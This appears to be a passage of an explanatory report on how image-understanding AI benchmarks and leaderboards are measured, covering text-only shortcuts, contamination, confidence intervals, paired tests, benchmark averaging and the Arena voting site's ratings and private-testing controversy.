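3. If desired, train a text-only model on the removed questions and any public training questions, and remove whatever else it can answer.
4. Score all the models, with images, on the questions that are left.

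They applied this to three models and skipped the optional third step. On MMMU-Pro, GPT-5.1 answered 829 of the 1,730 questions correctly without images, Gemini 2.5 Pro 858 and Gemini 3 Pro 772. Removing every question that any of them got right left 428. The scores with images changed as follows:

| | MMMU-Pro, % | MedXpertQA-MM, % | MicroVQA, % |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 81.0 → 72.8 | 77.8 → 52.3 | 68.8 → 23.2 |
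| GPT-5.1 | 76.0 → 67.1 | 65.5 → 41.1 | 61.5 → 15.4 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 68.0 → 68.2 | 65.9 → 39.1 | 63.5 → 22.1 |
| Questions left | 428 of 1,730 | 514 of 2,000 | 240 of 1,042 |

B-Clean removed 75% of MMMU-Pro, but some of those questions may not have been flawed, because a lucky guess by one model is enough to remove a question. If three models know nothing and guess independently among four options, at least one will be right on 1 − 0.75³ = 58% of the questions, and the procedure will remove them. With a fourth model, it would remove 68%.

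The same assumptions give a rough estimate of how many questions the models could answer from the text without guessing. If 42% of the questions that no model can answer from the text would remain after lucky guessing, the 428 remaining questions came from about 1,015 such questions. That means at least one model could answer about 715 questions, or 41% of the benchmark, from the text, and lucky guesses removed about 585 more. Models often make the same guess, so luck probably removed fewer. With ten options per question, guessing alone would have removed only about a third of the benchmark. Asadi and colleagues say the high removal rates don't necessarily reflect poor questions and list several other causes, but they don't mention guessing.

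The falling scores are also hard to interpret. Questions that a model can answer from the text tend to be easy, so removing them would lower the scores even if every model used the image on every question. B-Clean also tends to keep questions whose listed answer is wrong, because a model that answers them correctly without the image is marked wrong. If 3% of the MMMU-Pro questions had a wrong listed answer, they could make up as much as 12% of the 428 questions that B-Clean kept.

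The models score 15.4% to 23.2% on the cleaned version of MicroVQA, close to the 20% expected from guessing among five options. They may be unable to read the microscope images in these questions, or many of the remaining questions may be faulty. Someone would have to check the 240 questions by hand to find out.

Gemini 2.5 Pro's score on MMMU-Pro hardly changed after the cleaning, which means that it did about equally well on the removed questions and the ones that stayed. But it had answered 66% of the removed questions correctly without the images, so with them it should have done much better on those questions than on the rest. The "before" score most likely came from the harder version of the test, in which case the changes in the MMMU-Pro column don't measure the effect of the cleaning.

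### Telling the causes apart

A model can score well without the images by guessing, knowing the subject, picking up clues in the wording, or having seen the questions in training (contamination). More answer options reduce lucky guesses and better wording removes clues, but only new questions can fix contamination.

Brown, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Benchmark Designers Should "Train on the Test Set"*, separate knowledge from clues in the wording. They first score a small text-only model, Qwen2-7B, on the questions without special training. Then they split the benchmark into five parts, train the model on the questions and answers of four, and score it on the fifth, repeating this until they have scored it on every part. Any improvement must come from patterns that the questions share, because the model has never trained on the ones it is answering.

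On VSI-Bench, a test of spatial understanding in videos, the training raised the score from 24.7 to 42.7. More than half of the benchmark's counting questions had the answer 2. On CV-Bench, which covers basic vision tasks, the score rose from 47.3 to 60.3. In its questions about which of two objects was closer to the camera, books were the closer object 60 times out of 64.

On MMMU, the score fell from 34.2 to 33.6. Yet GPT-4o answered 52.3% of MMMU's multiple-choice questions correctly without images. Brown and colleagues conclude that this success comes mostly from what it learned in its original training. A stronger text-only model might still find patterns that this one missed.

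Testing a model without images doesn't show whether it answers from general knowledge or from having seen the test questions in training. Chen and colleagues tried to measure this contamination by comparing a multimodal model's no-image score with the score of the language model it was built from. They took a higher score for the multimodal model as a sign that test questions had leaked into its multimodal training data. On MMMU, Sphinx-X-MoE scored 43.6% without images, and its language model, Mixtral, scored 25.7%, a difference of 17.9 points.

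But Mixtral's score rose to 35.1% when the prompt included two worked examples, which cut the difference to 8.5 points. So about half of the apparent leak may come from refusals and badly formatted answers. The rest could come from legitimate training on similar questions. Outsiders also usually can't apply this test to closed models, because they can't access the underlying language model.

Asadi and colleagues found that, without images, Gemini 3 Pro did better on MicroVQA and MedXpertQA-MM when the prompt named the benchmark, which is another possible sign of contamination. The questions may have been in its training data, though it could also have learned only the style of their answers from the public examples.

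New questions of the same kind are the best test for contamination. Mercor, a company that sells expert-written data to AI developers, wrote 200 new questions in the style of MedXpertQA-MM and kept them private. GPT-5.6 Sol scored 79.5% on the public questions and 64.7% on the new ones. That drop alone is weak evidence of contamination, because the new questions may be harder. Comparing the drops of different models is more informative, since harder questions should affect them all. Gemini 3.7 Flash lost 20.8 points and GPT-5.4 lost 12.1, which suggests that the public test may have overstated Gemini's ability more. But with only 200 questions, that difference could be partly luck.

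New questions can also reveal memorisation that a no-image test misses. A model may have memorised a question together with its picture and produce the answer only when given both.

### Looking inside the model

Ben-Levi, Goldfeder and colleagues (2026), in *Mirage Probes*, looked for signs of mirages inside two open models, Ovis2.5-2B and Qwen3-VL-32B. They reworded each question in four ways and collected the models' answers with and without the image. If a model gave the same answer both times in very similar words, they labelled the answer it gave with the image as a mirage. If the model responded without the image that it needed one, they labelled the answer it gave with the image as genuine. They then trained simple classifiers, called probes, to distinguish the two groups using the model's internal activations.

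The simplest probes, using data from one main stage of the models' processing, were right 57% to 75% of the time on pairs of reworded questions, where guessing would give 50%. They did better than a classifier that used only the words of the answers, so the models' internal states seem to contain some information about the difference. The probes worked best on VQA-RAD, whose short questions contain few clues. The researchers suggest that there are two kinds of mirage. In one, the model answers from the text and ignores the picture, and in the other, it forms an internal representation of a picture that doesn't exist.

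They also propose a measure of how much the question's text helps the model, the Prior Harnessing Index:

PHI = log p(correct answer, given the question) − log p(correct answer, given only "What is the answer?").

For Ovis, the average was 1.20 on MMMU-Pro, 0.30 on MedXpertQA-MM and −0.41 on VQA-RAD. If the logarithms are natural, 1.20 means that the text of a typical MMMU-Pro question made the correct answer about 3.3 times as likely.

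The study does little to separate the causes of a high no-image score, because PHI rises whether the text helps through knowledge, clues or memorised questions. The labels are also doubtful, because a model can give the same answer with and without the image even if it used the image properly when it had it. Ben-Levi and colleagues acknowledge that the labels may contain errors and present the two kinds of mirage as a hypothesis. Testers can't run the probes on GPT, Gemini or Claude, because the probes require access to the model's internals.

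### Inflated scores and changed rankings

The evidence suggests that many benchmark scores overstate how much a model understands from images. After the correction for guessing among four options, the three models in the B-Clean study could still answer 26% to 33% of MMMU-Pro from the text alone. Artificial Analysis' *MMMU-Pro Benchmark* now ranks GPT-6.2 Astra first with 89%, but without Astra's no-image score, nobody can tell how much of that 89% depends on the images.

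The size of the problem depends on the test. Six open models lost 34 to 61 points when the images were removed from the benchmark described in *Do Vision-Language Models See or Guess?* (2026). The medical tests are a greater concern. Google's *Gemini 3 Pro* cites MedXpertQA-MM, VQA-RAD and MicroVQA as evidence that the model understands medical and biological images, but these are the three tests on which Asadi and colleagues found that text helped most.

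The claim that the rankings are wrong has much weaker support. Gemini 3 Pro stayed first on all three cleaned benchmarks. Asadi and colleagues point out that the order changed on two of them, but only GPT-5.1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro swapped places. On MMMU-Pro, Gemini 2.5 Pro moved ahead of GPT-5.1 by 1.1 points, or about five of the 428 questions. On MedXpertQA-MM, GPT-5.1 went from 0.4 points behind Gemini 2.5 Pro to 2.0 points ahead, or about ten of the 514 questions.

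Gaps this small can change by chance, and the confidence intervals in the next section show how easily. As a control, Brown and colleagues compared their own cleaning method with removing the same number of questions at random. A tester could run a similar check on B-Clean by drawing 1,000 random sets of 428 questions from MMMU-Pro and counting how often GPT-5.1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro switch order.

Gemini 3 Pro also had the lowest no-image score of the three models on all three benchmarks, so its lead did not come from answering more questions without the images. In a larger study, *Science Edge Evaluation* (2026), much of the difference between models also appeared only when they had the images. The 28 models answered 35.5% of science questions correctly with images and 21.0% without, and the spread between their scores was 38.6 points with images and 18.5 without.

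Still, a lead on a particular test can come entirely from the text. Chen and colleagues' results for the models of 2023 include an example:

| Benchmark | GPT-4V, with / without images | Gemini Pro Vision, with / without images | GPT-4V's lead with images | GPT-4V's lead without images |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI2D | 75.3 / 62.5 | 68.0 / 54.5 | 7.3 | 8.0 |
| MMMU | 53.6 / 45.1 | 44.4 / 39.4 | 9.2 | 5.7 |
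| MathVista | 44.7 / 25.4 | 36.0 / 24.5 | 8.7 | 0.9 |
| SEED | 71.6 / 28.4 | 64.3 / 27.9 | 7.3 | 0.5 |

GPT-4V led by at least seven points on all four tests. On MathVista and SEED, nearly all of the lead disappeared without the images, which is what a tester would expect if GPT-4V had the better eyesight. On AI2D, the lead was slightly larger without the images, so the test gives no reason to think that GPT-4V read the diagrams better. (Gemini received a plain grey image in place of each real one, because it could not run without an image, and this may have affected its no-image scores.)

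AI2D is also the test on which Claude 3 Opus led Gemini Ultra by 8.6 points. Without scores for both models with the images removed, that lead could reflect either better vision or better knowledge of school science.

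## Deciding whether one model is ahead

On a single attempt at MMMU's 900 validation questions, Gemini Ultra answered 535 correctly (59.4%) and GPT-4V 511 (56.8%), a lead of 24 questions for Gemini. Gemini may have been the better model, or the test may by chance have included a few more questions that suited it.

### Sampling error

Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, treats the questions in a benchmark as a random sample from a much larger pool of similar questions. The tester really wants to know how the model would score on the whole pool. The standard error (SE) estimates how far a score on the sample typically falls from that. For questions with only right and wrong answers, it is

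SE = √(p(1 − p) / n),

where p is the accuracy and n the number of questions. Adding and subtracting 1.96 standard errors gives the 95% confidence interval. If testers drew many sets of questions and calculated an interval from each, about 95% of the intervals would contain the score on the whole pool.

Gemini Ultra scored 59.4% on 900 questions, so its standard error is √(0.594 × 0.406 / 900), or 1.6 points, and the interval is 59.4% ± 3.2. Halving the interval requires four times as many questions. On the 428 MMMU-Pro questions that remained after B-Clean, the interval is about ±4.4 points, which is four times the gap that put Gemini 2.5 Pro ahead of GPT-5.1.

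These intervals cover only luck in the choice of questions. They leave out contamination, mistakes in the answer key and unequal prompts, so the real uncertainty is larger.

If the two models' results are independent, the standard error of the difference between them is

SE of the difference = √(SE_A² + SE_B²).

The difference between Gemini Ultra's and GPT-4V's scores has a standard error of 2.3 points. Gemini leads by 2.6 points, with a margin of two standard errors, or 4.6 points, either way. The results are therefore consistent with anything from a two-point deficit to a seven-point lead.

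Google reported a larger lead when it used Maj@32 for Gemini alone. That lead, 5.6 ± 4.5 points, would pass this test, but passing wouldn't show whether the lead came from a better model or from the more favorable procedure.

### Comparing answers question by question

Both models answered the same questions, and a question that is hard for one is usually hard for the other. A paired comparison uses this by looking only at the questions on which the models differ. Let b be the number that only model A gets right and c the number that only model B gets right. A's lead is (b − c) / n, and for right-or-wrong questions Miller's paired formula becomes

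SE of the lead = √(b + c − (b − c)² / n) / n.

The published tables give totals, not individual answers, so b and c are unknown for Gemini Ultra and GPT-4V. Only their difference, 24, is certain. This is how the result would change with the amount of disagreement:

| Questions on which the models differ | Only Gemini right | Only GPT-4V right | Standard error, points | 95% interval for Gemini's lead, points |
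|---|---|---|---|---|
| 438 (as if independent) | 231 | 207 | 2.3 | −1.9 to 7.2 |
| 300 | 162 | 138 | 1.9 | −1.1 to 6.4 |
| 200 | 112 | 88 | 1.6 | −0.4 to 5.7 |
| 100 | 62 | 38 | 1.1 | 0.5 to 4.8 |

The lead is statistically significant, meaning that the interval excludes zero, only if the models disagreed on about 150 questions or fewer. In that case, about 300 of the 365 questions Gemini missed would also be among the 389 that GPT-4V missed. That is possible, but it would be a lot of overlap for two models whose engineering scores were ten points apart.

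A paired test can detect a difference between two models that an unpaired test would miss. *Reading ≠ Seeing* (2026) tested 15 models on typography, with 1,000 questions each. Claude Sonnet 4.6 scored 58.6% and Doubao Seed 1.6 scored 54.6%. Their confidence intervals overlap, and the gap is only 1.8 standard errors, so an unpaired test would not separate them. McNemar's paired test, which uses only the questions that one model got right and the other got wrong, did separate them. GPT-5.2 scored 59.9%, 1.3 points more than Claude, but that lead would be significant only if there were fewer than about 45 such questions between the two.

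Overlapping intervals, like those of the top three models on MarrBench, don't settle whether one model is ahead. *English Word Sense Disambiguation in 2026* (2026), a study of language models, makes the same point. It also says that two models whose intervals don't overlap can still not differ significantly in a paired test. This can't happen with ordinary 95% intervals, because the standard error of a difference is never larger than the sum of the two separate standard errors.

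A tester can also work out in advance how large a lead the test is likely to detect. Miller calculates that detecting a true three-point lead 80% of the time takes about 970 questions, if the models' scores are moderately correlated and have no run-to-run variation. In practice, answers vary between runs, which raises the number. With MMMU's 900 questions, the detectable lead is about 6.5 points without pairing and 4.6 with pairing and a correlation of 0.5. The full MMMU test set, with 10,500 questions, would lower the unpaired figure to about two points.

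### Small tests and grouped questions

The simple formula breaks down on small tests. All 20 models scored zero on ZeroBench's 100 questions, and the formula gives each of them an interval of 0% ± 0, as if no further question could ever produce a correct answer. Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025), in *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals*, simulated thousands of small tests and found that nominal 95% intervals from the usual formula contained the true accuracy only 92.5% of the time with 100 questions. They recommend Bayesian intervals or the Wilson interval, which is

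(p + z²/2n ± z√(p(1 − p)/n + z²/4n²)) / (1 + z²/n), with z = 1.96.

The 95% Wilson interval for a score of 0 out of 100 runs from 0% to 3.7%. For Gemini Ultra's score on MMMU, the Wilson interval differs from the simpler normal-approximation interval by less than a tenth of a percentage point.

A test also provides less evidence than its number of questions suggests when several questions share an image. ChartQA has two human-written questions per chart on average, and DocVQA has about four per page. If a model misreads a chart, it may get every question about that chart wrong. In Miller's tests of Anthropic models on DROP, a reading test with about 16 questions per passage, the standard error rose from 0.44 to 1.34 once the calculation accounted for questions sharing a passage.

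A rough correction is to multiply the standard error by

√(1 + (m − 1)ρ),

where m is the number of questions per image and ρ is the correlation between results on questions about the same image. With four questions per page and a correlation of 0.2, the interval becomes 26% wider.

Qiu (2026), in *How Many Sources, Not Just How Many Problems*, measured how grouping related problems affects scores on text-only maths tests. A model's score had a standard deviation between draws of 2.7 points when 100 problems came from 100 different templates, and 9.2 points when they were ten variants of each of ten templates. With ten variants per template, intervals that ignored the grouping contained the true score only 51% of the time. For image tests with a fixed budget, it's usually better to add more images than more questions about each image.

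### How the weights change the order

More questions reduce sampling error, but they don't determine how much each subject should count. MMMU's validation set has 30 questions for each of its 30 subjects. Grouped by discipline, that is 120 questions in art and design, 150 each in business, science, and health and medicine, 120 in the humanities and social science, and 210 in technology and engineering. These counts fit the published scores of GPT-4V and Gemini Ultra, because every discipline score corresponds to a whole number of correct answers.

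The scores by discipline that Anthropic published for Claude 3 Opus give a total of 59.7%, not the 59.4% in the same table. Four of the six discipline scores also don't correspond to whole numbers of questions. Anthropic may have averaged several runs or grouped the questions differently.

Here are the totals under four ways of weighting the same discipline scores:

| Weighting | Gemini Ultra | Claude 3 Opus | GPT-4V |
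|---|---|---|---|
| By validation questions | 59.4 | 59.7 | 56.8 |
| All six disciplines equal | 61.2 | 60.9 | 59.0 |
| By number of questions in the full test set | 57.3 | 57.8 | 55.1 |
| By validation questions, without technology and engineering | 63.2 | 62.4 | 62.9 |

Gemini and Opus each come first twice. Gemini answers 24 more questions correctly than GPT-4V, but technology and engineering accounts for 22 of them. On the other 690 questions, Gemini leads by two.

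The third row uses the subject mix of Yue and colleagues' test set, which has nearly as many science questions as engineering questions. None of these weightings is the correct one, and a hospital or an architecture firm would choose others.

### Variation between runs

Most models choose their words partly at random, so the same model can get a question right on Monday and wrong on Tuesday. Miller splits the variance of a score into two parts:

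variance = (V_questions + V_runs / K) / n,

where V_questions reflects differences in difficulty between questions, V_runs is the average variance between repeated answers to the same question, and K is the number of runs. Repeating the test reduces only the second part. In Miller's example, the model's chance of success is spread evenly from 0 to 100% across the questions. With 900 questions, the standard error falls from 1.7 points with one run to 1.2 with four, and it can't go below 1.0 however many runs the tester pays for.

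Run-to-run variation matters most on small tests. When Anthropic repeated its majority vote over 32 answers on GPQA Diamond, Claude 3 Opus scored in the low 60s on some repeats and in the mid-to-high 50s on others. For a test the size of GPQA Diamond, which has 198 questions, Miller calculates that ten runs instead of one reduce the smallest reliably detectable lead from 13.2 points to 7.5.

*Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* (2025) recommends pairing for the same reason. Pairing can reveal differences several times smaller, especially when results vary more between runs than between questions.

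Testers sometimes remove the randomness by setting a model's temperature to zero, which makes it choose the most probable next token each time. Anthropic did this for all the Claude 3 image results. This makes the score more repeatable but not necessarily more accurate. A model with a 60% chance of answering a true-or-false question correctly will now always get it right, and one with a 40% chance will always get it wrong. The score still depends on chance, because it depends on which questions happen to fall on either side of 50%, and averaging repeated runs can't reduce that.

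### VIALS-AA and answers that are right every time

Testers may also want to measure run-to-run variation. *VIALS-AA* (2026), Artificial Analysis' version of a benchmark by the company Handshake AI, asks models questions about scientific images and lets them run code and use tools to inspect the images. Each model attempts all 161 tasks three times and gets credit for a task only if all three answers are correct, a measure called pass^3.

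In one task, the model has to find a numbered protein spot in an image of a gel and estimate its molecular weight from the scale at the side. GPT-6 Astra enlarged the image once, looked at it and gave the correct range, 40–50 kilodaltons, in six turns. Claude Sonnet 5.5 measured the scale, drew reference lines and got the same answer in 18 turns. Grok 4.7 took 27 turns and viewed images 20 times, but answered 50–70, apparently because it measured the printed label instead of the spot.

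On 6 November 2026, Gemini 4 Carbon came first with 103 of 161 tasks, or 64%. GPT-6 Astra had 63%, two tasks fewer. Claude Opus 5.5 scored 61%, Claude Sonnet 5.5 60% and GPT-6.1 Sol 59%. With this many tasks, each score has a 95% interval of seven or eight points either way. Even the five-point gap between Carbon and Sol would be significant only if there were about 16 or fewer tasks where one succeeded and the other failed. The ranking is therefore weak evidence of which model is better. The models differ much more clearly in cost. Sol cost $0.06 per task, about a thirtieth of what Opus cost.

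Kimi K3.1 Pro scored only 45%, although it solved about as many tasks at least once as Astra did:

| | GPT-6 Astra | Kimi K3.1 Pro |
|---|---|---|
| Correct in at least one of three runs | about 75% | about 75% |
| Correct in all three runs (pass^3) | 63% | 45% |
| Correct in only one or two runs | about 12% | about 30% |
| Average accuracy in a single run (pass@1) | about 67–71% | about 55–65% |

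The last row follows from the others, because a task that a model solves once or twice in three runs adds a third or two thirds of a task to its average. Astra leads by 18 points on pass^3, more than three standard errors even without pairing, but its lead on a single attempt could be from 2 to 16 points. Pass^3 magnifies differences in single-attempt success. A model with a 90% chance of success on every task would score 73% on pass^3, and one with an 80% chance would score 51%.

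Artificial Analysis requires three correct answers because scientists can't rely on a result that changes between runs. That is a good reason when nobody will check the answers, as when software reads thousands of gels overnight. Pass@1 is more suitable for someone who asks one question and can live with an occasional mistake. If answers are quick and easy to check, the share of tasks solved at least once is more useful, since the user can keep trying until an answer passes the check.

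### Averages over many benchmarks

Many rankings average a model's scores on several benchmarks. Claude 3 Opus averages 73.6 on the five image benchmarks that Anthropic and Google both reported, compared with 72.7 for Gemini Ultra and 70.4 for GPT-4V. Opus ranks above Gemini Ultra only because its large lead on AI2D outweighs smaller losses on other benchmarks.

Averaging ranks instead of scores puts Gemini first, with an average rank of 1.4 to Opus's 1.6. Using ranks prevents a test with widely spread scores from dominating the average, but a lead of 0.1 points counts the same as one of 20. Rescaling the scores so that every test has the same spread keeps some information about the size of a lead, but the result depends on which other models are included.

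Missing scores can distort a ranking more. Without a score on MathVista, its weakest benchmark, GPT-4V would have averaged 75.5 on the other four and come first, despite trailing both rivals on every test. The safest remedy is to average scores only from tests that every model took. Some indices that link scores across years estimate the missing results instead.

Overlap between tests is harder to spot. If three of four benchmarks are about charts, charts make up three quarters of the average. In *Redundancy Principles for MLLMs Benchmarks*, Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2025) measured overlap by comparing how two tests rank the same models, using results for more than 100 multimodal models on over 20 benchmarks. Among four maths tests, MathVista's ranking matched the others least. Some 30% to 40% of its questions fell outside traditional mathematics, and removing such questions brought its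 ranking closer to the others. A test that ranks models differently from similar tests may therefore measure something valuable that they miss, or something irrelevant.

They also found that most benchmarks could drop half their questions and still rank the models almost identically. This is compatible with Miller's advice to use about a thousand questions, because a ranking of 50 models with widely spread scores can stay nearly the same while close neighbours swap places. For a tester comparing two leading models, halving the number of questions makes the confidence interval 41% wider.

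The overlap between benchmarks was much greater among the 50 weakest models than among the 50 strongest, probably because weak models tend to improve at everything together. *BenchScope* (2026) estimates, from the scores of 4,576 language models, that six text benchmarks provide only as much information as 1.66 independent ones. The overlap would probably be smaller in a comparison of three leading models, so their separate scores deserve more attention than that figure suggests.

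*A Statistical Audit of Physical AI Benchmark Redundancy* (2026) examines 12 tests of how well models understand physical space and objects, using scores from companies' model cards and papers. Scores on some of the tests are easy to predict from the other 11, so a plain average in effect counts what those tests share several times. A reader who cares about one task can avoid this problem by using that task's score instead of the average.

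### Reporting groups instead of single ranks

The model at the top of a table usually owes its position partly to luck. If ten equally good models each answered 900 questions and their luck was independent, the top scorer would land about 2.5 points above its true level on average.

Xu, Thomadsen and colleagues (2026), in *SOTA or Luck?*, estimated this effect on 14 leaderboards by repeatedly drawing random samples of the tasks and re-ranking the models. On SWE-bench Verified, a software test with 173 models and 500 tasks, they lowered the top score from 79.2% to 78.3% and placed 13 models in the leading group. Twelve of the 14 leaderboards had more than one model in the leading group, and these groups would have been larger if they had used 95% intervals instead of 80%.

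Neuhof and Benjamini (2026), in *Rank Intervals for Leaderboards*, warn that ordinary resampling works badly when models are truly level. In their simulations with ties, its rank intervals contained the true ranks only 66% of the time. Xu and colleagues draw smaller samples than usual to deal with this. Neuhof and Benjamini compare the models in pairs, which is easier to explain and gives a practical rule for reporting M models on one test:

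1. Publish each score with its 95% interval and the number of questions and images.
2. Run a paired test on every pair of models. Apply a stricter threshold when there are many pairs, because ten equally good models make 45 pairs, and about two of those would look significant at the usual 5% level.
3. For each model, count the models that are significantly better (u) and significantly worse (w). Its rank range runs from u + 1 to M − w.
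4. Print the range in place of a single rank, and put every model whose range includes first place in the leading group.

*Overview of SHROOM-Visions 2026* (2026), the report on a contest to detect false statements by multimodal models, prints a range of ranks beside each score. If two models share a range, the test was too small to tell which is better, and they may not be equally good. The ranges are more informative than the leading group alone, because two models in that group can each differ significantly from models ranked next to the other.

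Without the question-by-question answers, Gemini Ultra, Claude 3 Opus and GPT-4V have to be compared on MMMU with unpaired tests, and none of the three gaps between them is significant. Each model would have a rank range of 1 to 3.

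## Ranking models by people's votes

Many questions about pictures, such as what a cartoon means, have no single correct answer, and one accurate description of a photograph can be much more useful than another. Voting sites avoid this problem by asking the person who wrote the question which answer they prefer. Chatbot Arena, now called Arena, began ranking models on image questions in June 2024. LMSYS's *The Multimodal Arena is Here!* (2024) announced the first results, with GPT-4o in first place after 17,429 votes in about two weeks. By 13 March 2026, the vision ranking covered 102 models and 694,202 votes.

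### From a vote to a rating

A visitor uploads an image with a question, compares the answers of two unnamed models, and votes for one of them, a tie, or "both bad".

Arena converts the votes into ratings with the Bradley-Terry model, a statistical method that gives each model a single strength. If models A and B have ratings R_A and R_B, the probability that a voter prefers A is

1 / (1 + 10^((R_B − R_A)/400)).

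The software finds the ratings that best fit all the votes. In March 2026, the top Google model was rated 1,288 and the top Anthropic model 1,208. The exponent is (1,208 − 1,288)/400 = −0.2, and 10^−0.2 is about 0.63, so the formula predicts that voters would prefer the Google model in 1/1.63, or 61%, of comparisons. A model with a 100-point lead would win about 64% of comparisons, and one with a 10-point lead only 51.4%. A 51.4% result would need about 4,600 direct votes between the two models to be statistically significant.

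The formula can also compare models that voters have never seen side by side. If A beats B 64% of the time and B beats C 64% of the time, it predicts that A will beat C 76% of the time. The prediction can fail if the models have different strengths, for example if one is better with jokes and another with invoices.

Ratings also only compare models with each other, so the top model may still give many bad answers. GPT-4o led the first vision ranking, but VentureBeat pointed out that it scored 47.1% on CharXiv, compared with 80.5% for people.

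### Who votes, and on what

*VisionArena* (Chou, Dunlap and colleagues, 2024) published 230,000 conversations from the site, held between February and September 2024. In 200,000 of them, a user talked to a single model. The other 30,000 were battles, in which a user compared two anonymous models and voted.

Most of the questions required reading text in the image. People asked for help with homework, code, tables and diagrams, or asked for someone to identify a painting or explain a joke. Chou and colleagues think most users worked in science and technology and lived in North America, Europe or East Asia. They list medicine, geospatial work and visual assistance among the uses that the data cover poorly, so the ratings are weak evidence of how well a model would work in a hospital.

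The battles contained more captioning, humor and creative writing than the single-model chats, which had more homework, coding and diagrams. Chou and colleagues suspect that people with everyday work to do went straight to a commercial model they could use for free. Only battles counted toward the ratings, so the ranking gave extra weight to captioning, humor and creative writing. That could affect which model came first, because an experimental version of Gemini 1.5 Pro led overall but GPT-4o led on diagrams, coding and reading text.

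According to Arena's *Leaderboard Changelog* (2026), Arena began turning 10% of single-model chats into battles in March 2026 and has counted the resulting votes since May. These battles tend to involve longer and harder requests.

To check the quality of the votes, Chou and colleagues had four PhD students judge a sample of the battles. Ratings based on the students' 516 judgements correlated at 0.88 with those based on the public's votes. On a smaller set of 100 battles, users agreed with the experts 72% of the time when ties were left out, and the experts agreed with one another 77% of the time. This is good evidence that most people don't vote carelessly, but it doesn't show that they prefer correct answers, because the experts were also asked which answer they preferred.

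### Replacing the voters with a judge model

A new model may need days or weeks to collect enough votes. *WildVision* (2024) describes a faster method, in which GPT-4o judges each model's answer against a reference answer from Claude 3 Sonnet. Because the reference is the same for every model, a new model needs only one comparison per question, however many rivals it has. The results had a correlation of 0.94 with ratings based on 8,076 votes from a separate voting site.

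Chou and colleagues built a similar test from 500 of their own users' questions, with GPT-4 Turbo as the reference. GPT-4o judged every pair of answers twice, with their positions swapped, to reduce position bias. They compared both tests with the Chatbot Arena ranking of 16 models. Based on the correlations they report, their test put about 6 of the 120 pairs of models in the opposite order from the Arena, and the WildVision test about 18.

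The questions may explain the difference, since theirs came from the site whose ranking they were trying to predict. The choice of reference probably doesn't, because their test agreed with the ranking just as well when they used Claude 3 Sonnet as the reference. High agreement also means that the judge predicts votes well, including any cast for the wrong reasons. The judge also adds the biases described earlier, and GPT-4o was one of the 16 models it ranked.

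### Long answers and unchecked answers

Chou and colleagues measured the effect of style by adding terms to the rating formula for differences in length and formatting. Length had by far the largest effect, with a coefficient of 0.46 for captioning and 0.19 for homework. Headings and bulleted lists made little difference. After this adjustment, InternVL2, an open model that wrote unusually long answers, fell in most categories, and Claude 3 Haiku rose.

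Some companies may be training their models to write long or attractively formatted answers to win votes. A formula that adjusts the rankings for length can overcorrect, because a longer description may contain more of what the user wanted to know, and the formula can't fully separate length from useful content.

It's harder to tell whether voters check the answers against the image. One user uploaded a transit map and asked which line connected two stations. Claude 3.5 Sonnet answered the Bullet line, GPT-4o the Midnight line and Gemini the Sunrise line. A voter would have had to trace the route to pick the correct answer. Chou and colleagues found this example among conversations that users had marked "both bad", so at least some people notice mistakes. Users chose "both bad" in 31% of homework battles and 11% of captioning battles, which also suggests that they respond to errors. This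 evidence doesn't show how often people vote for a confident wrong answer, and Chou and colleagues stress that the ratings measure preference, not factual accuracy.

Some votes have had little to do with visual understanding. In September 2025, Arena found that people were asking models in the vision section to generate images, which those models weren't set up to do, and it removed those votes. It also began filtering out people with statistically odd voting patterns. When it started turning chats into battles, it found that voters favored the answer on the left. Models also had an advantage if they came from the same company as the model that had written the earlier replies. Arena now corrects the ratings for both effects.

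### Private variants and "The Leaderboard Illusion"

The most serious criticism concerns the companies being ranked. *The Leaderboard Illusion* (2025) showed that Chatbot Arena let a small group of companies test several versions of a model privately and publish only the score of the one they chose. Meta, Google and Amazon benefited most. At the extreme, one company tested 27 variants. The researchers had a stake themselves, having begun the study after noticing that the site showed voters their own open model, Aya Expanse, less often than commercial models.

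In their simulation, testing ten variants raised the best score by about 100 points. They also submitted several variants to the real site and reported that even identical or nearly identical models gained from the practice. An unsigned rebuttal, *Feedback on Figure 7*, objects that the simulation draws scores from a bell curve instead of calculating them from votes, so its result depends entirely on the curve's width. The rebuttal's own simulation found negligible differences after 50 identical variants.

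A rough calculation supports the rebuttal on identical variants. The best of ten random draws from a bell curve is, on average, 1.54 standard deviations above the mean. A rating with an interval of ±15 points has a standard error of about 7.7, so picking the best of ten identical models would add about 12 points. A gain of 100 points would require a standard deviation of about 65, which means voters would have to like some variants much more than others. Most of that gain would reflect a real preference for the chosen variant.

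That doesn't make the practice fair, because a company with more private tests has more chances to learn what Arena's voters like. The site's operators replied in a statement, quoted by The Decoder, that it is "a positive thing" if testing helps companies suit millions of people's preferences. That argument is reasonable if the goal is a pleasant chatbot, but less so if buyers read the ranking as a measure of ability.

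The argument also assumes that the company releases the model it tested. In April 2025, Meta's Llama 4 got a high rating from a version customized to appeal to voters, which differed from the one people could download. In a statement reproduced by Willison (2025), the operators wrote that Meta should have made this clearer. They added the downloadable version to the site and promised to update their rules.

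The study also found that the site had stopped showing 205 of 243 models to voters but officially listed only 47 as retired. This matters because the rating formula uses shared opponents to compare models that are rarely or never paired directly.

In LMArena's *Our Response to 'The Leaderboard Illusion' Writeup*, the operators argued that the bias from picking the best score disappears quickly as new votes come in. They also promised clearer rules on private testing and retired models. Arena's *Live and Community-Driven LLM Evaluation* (2026) sets out the rules as of 30 April 2026:

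- Every company may test several unreleased variants under anonymous labels, within the limits of Arena's system.
- If a model was tested anonymously before its release, its score is marked "preliminary" until it has enough new votes.
- If a company wants a score published before general release, it must confirm in writing that it will release the same model.
- Once Arena starts testing a public model, it can't stop the test or withhold the score.
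- Arena keeps a public list of retired models.

Collecting new votes is a good way to correct lucky scores, because the company can't choose among those votes. The rules don't stop companies from tuning models to voters' preferences, and Arena still gives them conversation data from their private tests.

### The vision standings

The table shows selected standings from Arena (2026) for 13 March 2026. The names of the leading models come from AI Info Trend's *Which AI Model Reigns Supreme in 2026?* and CodeSOTA's *AI Vision Arena*. The values in the last column come from the rating formula.

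| Position | Model | Rating and interval | Range of ranks | Votes | Predicted share of wins for Gemini 3 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Gemini 3 Pro | 1,288 ± 8 | 1–4 | 13,037 | – |
| 2 | Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview | 1,279 ± 10 | 1–5 | 6,186 | 51% |
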